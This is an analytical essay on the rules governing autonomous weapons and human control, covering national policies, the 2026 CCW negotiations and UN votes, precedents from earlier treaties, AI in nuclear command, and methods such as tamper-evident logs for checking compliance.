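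One argument for Anthropic's position is that the maker of a tool usually knows its failure rates better than the buyer does. A maker can also refuse to certify a tool for a use it wasn't built for. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model.

The fear that a supplier might change a model during a war seems to me a reasonable ground for strict contract terms. But planners can work around a published restriction, so blacklisting a company over one looks excessive. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because if each supplier sets its own limits, the rules for autonomous weapons depend on who wins the contract, and another company may accept the work that Anthropic refused. Congress could settle the matter for every supplier by deciding whether a human must approve lethal attacks.

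### Rules in Britain, Israel, China and Russia

The United States publishes more about how it approves autonomous weapons than the other four countries do.

| State | Main public document | Does it require a human to approve each attack? | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | Results of reviews; any 2026 update |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI policy (2022); directive on dependable AI (2024) | No, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" | Detailed rules of engagement |
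| Israel | No comparable directive known | Unknown | The military's targeting directives |
| China | Position paper on military AI (2021) | No; it calls for human control in general terms | The army's rules on who may authorise fire |
| Russia | Defence ministry concept for AI weapons (2022), known abroad mainly from a summary | No such rule known | How commanders apply it |

Britain's 2022 policy opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement "throughout their lifecycle". A lifecycle includes design and testing, so much of that involvement could come long before an attack. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined. So if an official promises that Britain won't have fully autonomous weapons, no one can check which weapons the promise covers. The policy may not be settled, since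 a press report in 2026 suggested that Britain might let AI choose targets in war.

Israel's military has described some of its rules but keeps the text secret. In its 2024 response to the Lavender report, it said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how long such a check should take or whether the same rule applies to a drone that finds its own target.

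China stated in a 2021 diplomatic paper addressed to other governments that weapons must remain under human control. The paper doesn't specify whether a Chinese battery commander may leave his missiles in automatic mode, though the army presumably has orders that do.

Russia also says it supports human control but insists that each state should decide what form it takes. Under that position, choosing the area a drone will search could count as a commander's control. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U drone, Russian forces may already be using it this way. No published Russian rule makes clear whether this is allowed.

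## International commitments on human control

Russian diplomats defend the same position abroad. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), now 128 states, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Most want a treaty that would at least partly define human control, instead of leaving the definition to each government. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block one.

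### Ban some, regulate the rest

The most widely supported proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armies may use the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the ban to cover weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that target people, a position it repeated in a November statement reported by A News.

Under such a treaty, South Korea couldn't let a sentry gun fire at people on its own. An army couldn't use a drone whose software changed in flight if nobody could foresee what it would attack. Drones that hunt radars, such as the Harop, would stay legal, but their use might be limited to a set time and area. A ship could still use its Phalanx automatically against missiles.

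Supporters of this design disagree about what to ban. Soldiers are lawful targets, so a ban on weapons that target people would be new law. Some governments would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which the laws of war already forbid. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the November talks, said states still had to work out which weapons they could ban under humanitarian law and which they should regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*.

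### What five military powers want

Several countries that build autonomous weapons explained their positions at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting.

The American delegate asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions, arguing that states still hadn't worked out how existing law applies to these weapons or when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. This sounds like a request for more time rather than a refusal. But in March the Americans had reportedly objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which is closer to the wording of their own directive.

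Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. In a 2024 comment to the UN quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia also rejected terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "traceability" because international law doesn't clearly define them.

Israel has argued in earlier rounds that existing law is enough and that more precise autonomous weapons could spare civilians.

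In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it described them as weapons that nobody can switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that go on learning by themselves. Few armies would want such weapons, so the ban would restrict China very little. In September its delegate asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

India worries that a treaty would stigmatise technology with peaceful uses and hold back research. Its ambassador also asked for more time to deliberate and said that states "inhabit different security realities", which is a reasonable point from a country with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

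### The September report

The CCW's expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The non-binding report defines autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and states that their use requires "control and human judgment". It also lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

Reaching consensus took concessions that some delegations criticized. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil's delegate said the text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, and no longer clearly prohibited weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit. Russia had objected to most of those words in 2024, though that doesn't prove it had them removed. Delegations also disagreed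 about whether the two-part design had survived. France said the report confirmed it, while Cuba regretted its loss.

The definition was stronger than the rest. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record on 4 September that a weapon counts as autonomous because of "what a system is capable of doing", whatever its designers built it for. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" chosen by people can be a particular formation but not a whole class of targets, which closely matched the Pentagon's explanation.

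### The October vote

In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The previous year's resolution went less far. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), it asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation".

General Assembly resolutions don't oblige anyone to negotiate, and a government gives up little by voting for one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots later counted more than 95 countries that spoke up for a treaty at the November conference. The votes and these smaller counts measure different things, but the counts are probably a better guide to how many governments would work for a treaty.

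### Five days and a night in November

The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The version that won majority support aimed for a binding protocol by 2028. Campaigners wanted faster action, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year deadline, which about a dozen states backed.

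The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain |
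| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorised any negotiations. Russia had also blocked the agenda on the opening day. Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how members apply the convention's existing rules.

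The talks on the text took place behind closed doors, and Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Press reports broadly support his account. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as the opponents who weakened the deal, while the Los Angeles Times attributes the charge against Russia and the United States to activists. The accounts are most specific about Russia, including the words it rejected and the excuse it gave, and vaguer about what the Americans and Israelis objected to that night.

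The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument, and must recommend its legal form. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a binding treaty. In 2019 a UN resolution that Russia sponsored set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted a binding treaty five years later. Unlike the autonomous weapons group, however, that committee could vote and had a mandate that named a convention as the goal.

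### Whether a treaty would disarm only those who obey it

Singapore's delegate made the best case for waiting, arguing that a binding treaty without the states that have these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". A harsher version is that honest countries would give up useful weapons while dishonest ones kept them.

Earlier agreements offer some evidence.

| Agreement | Major powers outside | What changed | Where it gave way |
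|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None of the largest | No army made them a regular weapon | Lasers that damage sensors or measure distance stayed legal |
| Landmines, 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India | Legal trade nearly stopped; the United States barely used antipersonnel mines after 1991 | Russia laid them across Ukraine; five NATO members that border Russia left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 |
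| Cluster munitions, 2008 | United States, Russia, China, India | Members destroyed their declared stocks; the last American maker stopped in 2016 | Russia and Ukraine both used them, and the United States supplied Ukraine's from 2023 |

The landmine treaty influenced even countries that never joined. The Landmine Monitor, an annual report published by campaigners, recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, though the end of several wars also helped, and the numbers later rose again. Countries showed restraint while their armies could do without mines, but that restraint weakened badly once they feared invasion. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the treaty for that reason, and some of them are building drone lines along the borders where they fear invasion.

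The blinding-laser ban held better, and the major powers joined it, but they gave up little by doing so. It was adopted before armies depended on the weapon, and it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The September definition of autonomous weapons, by contrast, applies regardless of the designer's purpose. That makes it harder to evade, but it also covers many weapons that armies already rely on.

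Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons. A factory that makes landmines makes nothing else, so a bank or a parliament can refuse to deal with it. But a drone that can hunt people may differ from a legal one only in its software, and its image recognition has many harmless uses.

How much military capability a country would lose by complying with a treaty depends on what the treaty bans. The ICRC's version would let it keep automatic missile defences and, within limits, use autonomous weapons against radars and tanks. It would lose drones that find and kill soldiers without human approval, which could hurt a country that has to stop infantry under heavy jamming, as Ukraine does. Such a country could still steer drones through fibre-optic cables, or have a pilot mark each soldier before the link fails. Complying would therefore put a country at a disadvantage, as the sceptics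 argue, but they are wrong to treat it as disarmament.

A treaty could also let members answer a violation in kind. Many states that joined the 1925 ban on gas warfare reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield, though fear of retaliation was only one reason. But under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, every member would keep the forbidden software ready, which would make it even harder to tell whether anyone was using it.

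Landmine and cluster-munition campaigners got their treaties by leaving the CCW, where the consensus rule had blocked them. Løvold wants governments to do the same, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Russia calls any other forum counterproductive. South Africa and South Korea also warned in September against splitting the talks, although South Africa wants a treaty. A treaty from outside the CCW would probably be stricter, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

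### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments find it easier to agree on the principle of human control when the weapons are nuclear. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had said so together. The statement did not define its terms or provide a way to check compliance.

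In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command systems, which calls for human control and oversight of those systems. Well over 100 states voted for it, a few dozen abstained and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. Both countries promise human control in their own policies, so their votes suggest only that neither wants other countries to write the terms.

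Both governments and France referred to human control in their national reports for the spring 2026 review conference of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The principle remained undeveloped, and in July the Arms Control Association still found no active discussions among the major nuclear states about putting it into practice.

Reports around the APEC summit of Pacific economies in November 2026 pointed to talks on human control between the United States, China and Russia. Their outcome is unclear. Adding Russia to the 2024 statement would have some value because Russia inherited Perimeter, but Perimeter would already comply with that statement if it had officers in its bunker.

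### Why promises about software are hard to check

A rival can't see from outside whether a weapon will wait for human approval, and an operator can switch many weapons between waiting for approval and acting without it.

The September definition solves part of this problem. Like the Pentagon's directive, it counts a gun with both manual and autonomous modes as autonomous, so a government can't escape the rules by promising to use only the manual mode. But if the rules regulate such a gun without banning it, inspectors still have to find out which mode the crew used on a given day.

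In a few cases, inspectors can rule out human approval after launch by looking at the hardware. A drone with no radio receiver or cable can't receive that approval. Finding a receiver doesn't prove that the drone waits for approval, because its software may ignore the receiver.

### Logs, inspections and missing cables

Every weapon could log its mode, its targets, and when someone approved each attack. If approvals typically came 0.3 seconds after the machine's request, investigators would know that nobody had thought about the attacks before approving them.

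The obvious way to cheat is to rewrite the log afterwards. A known mathematical technique can expose this. A hash function turns any text into a short "fingerprint", and changing one letter of the text changes the fingerprint completely. Each fingerprint in the log would also depend on the one before it:

*fingerprint n* = hash(*fingerprint n − 1*, *entry n*)

Every evening the army would send the latest fingerprint of its log to a neutral body, which could learn nothing about the attacks from it. If investigators later demanded the log, the neutral body would recalculate the chain of fingerprints. Any change to an old entry would produce a different final fingerprint.

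Investigators could then check a sample. If a share *f* of attacks broke the rules, the chance that a random sample of *k* entries contains at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5 per cent of attacks were in breach, a random sample of 20 entries would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one violation, and a sample of 50 would have a 92 per cent chance.

The mathematics protects only what the log contains. An army could enter false approvals from the start or leave some weapons out. An attack drone destroys its log when it explodes, and jamming may stop it from sending a copy. If the army blames jamming for the missing 5 per cent, the sample will look clean. So a log is more useful for explaining an accident than for catching a determined cheat. It also has a diplomatic advantage, because nobody has to hand over source code. Türkiye insisted in September that the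 expert group's report must not require that.

Inspectors could also examine procedures. Suppose a unit claims that its operators spend 30 seconds approving each attack, and it plans for 100 drones to attack within five minutes. Those approvals would take 50 minutes of work, so the unit needs at least ten operators. If it has only three consoles, its claim can't be true. Consoles, rosters and training courses are harder to change quickly than a software setting. But a unit can stage its procedures for inspectors, and few governments would admit inspectors during a war, when the temptation to drop the approval step is greatest.

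Physical separation looks more promising for nuclear weapons. A state could disconnect its warning computers from its launch system, as Kimball proposes, or store its warheads away from its missiles. An inspector can confirm a missing cable or a missile without a warhead more easily than the behaviour of a neural network. But no nuclear power is likely to let a rival trace the wiring of its command network, because the visit would show the rival what to attack. Separate storage is easier to show an inspector, but it rules out a quick launch, so states that rely on launching under attack won't accept it for the missiles they plan to launch that way.

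Shared definitions would require the least of governments and would have to come first, since nobody can accuse a government of breaking a rule whose meaning is in dispute. The September text defines the weapon quite well but leaves "control and human judgment" very open to interpretation. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase doesn't require constant direct control. The United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange accounts of how they apply the law to these weapons, and India made a similar proposal. Such exchanges would prove little by themselves but might reveal the differences in practice that worry Jiang.

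### What a pledge would have to specify

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". One simple test of a pledge is whether it forbids anything a government might otherwise do. The Biden–Xi statement forbids a machine from deciding alone to launch, but it still allows a president to respond to a warning interpreted by AI by choosing from a list ranked by AI, with three minutes to think.

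The right-hand column shows what a stricter pledge might contain. These terms are illustrations and come from no government.

| Question | Biden–Xi statement | Stricter pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps need a person? | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Confirming the attack, choosing the response and sending the order |
| What must that person see? | Not specified | Evidence from two kinds of sensor, with no AI model handling both |
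| How much time must they have? | Not specified | At least ten minutes after the second sensor confirms an attack |
| What must machines never have? | Not specified | Any connection from warning software to launch controls |
| When does the pledge lapse? | Not specified | Never, even in war or after the leader's death |
| How can the other side check? | Not specified | Demonstrations, notice of major changes and a channel for complaints |

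The row on time shows why governments prefer vague promises. If a nearby submarine fires, an American president may have to order a launch by minute 12, so a rule guaranteeing ten minutes to decide after confirmation would usually rule out launching under attack. Supporters of prompt launch would call that a fatal flaw, but its critics want the rule in order to prevent such launches.

A pledge on conventional weapons would need similar detail. It could require an operator to see an image of any person before a weapon attacks them, limit searches for vehicles to 30 minutes and ten square kilometres, and cancel a weapon's permission to fire when the time runs out. Governments would argue over each number, but an officer could follow such a rule and an investigator could tell whether the officer had complied. In September, Panama's delegate regretted that the expert group's report no longer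 included guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice.
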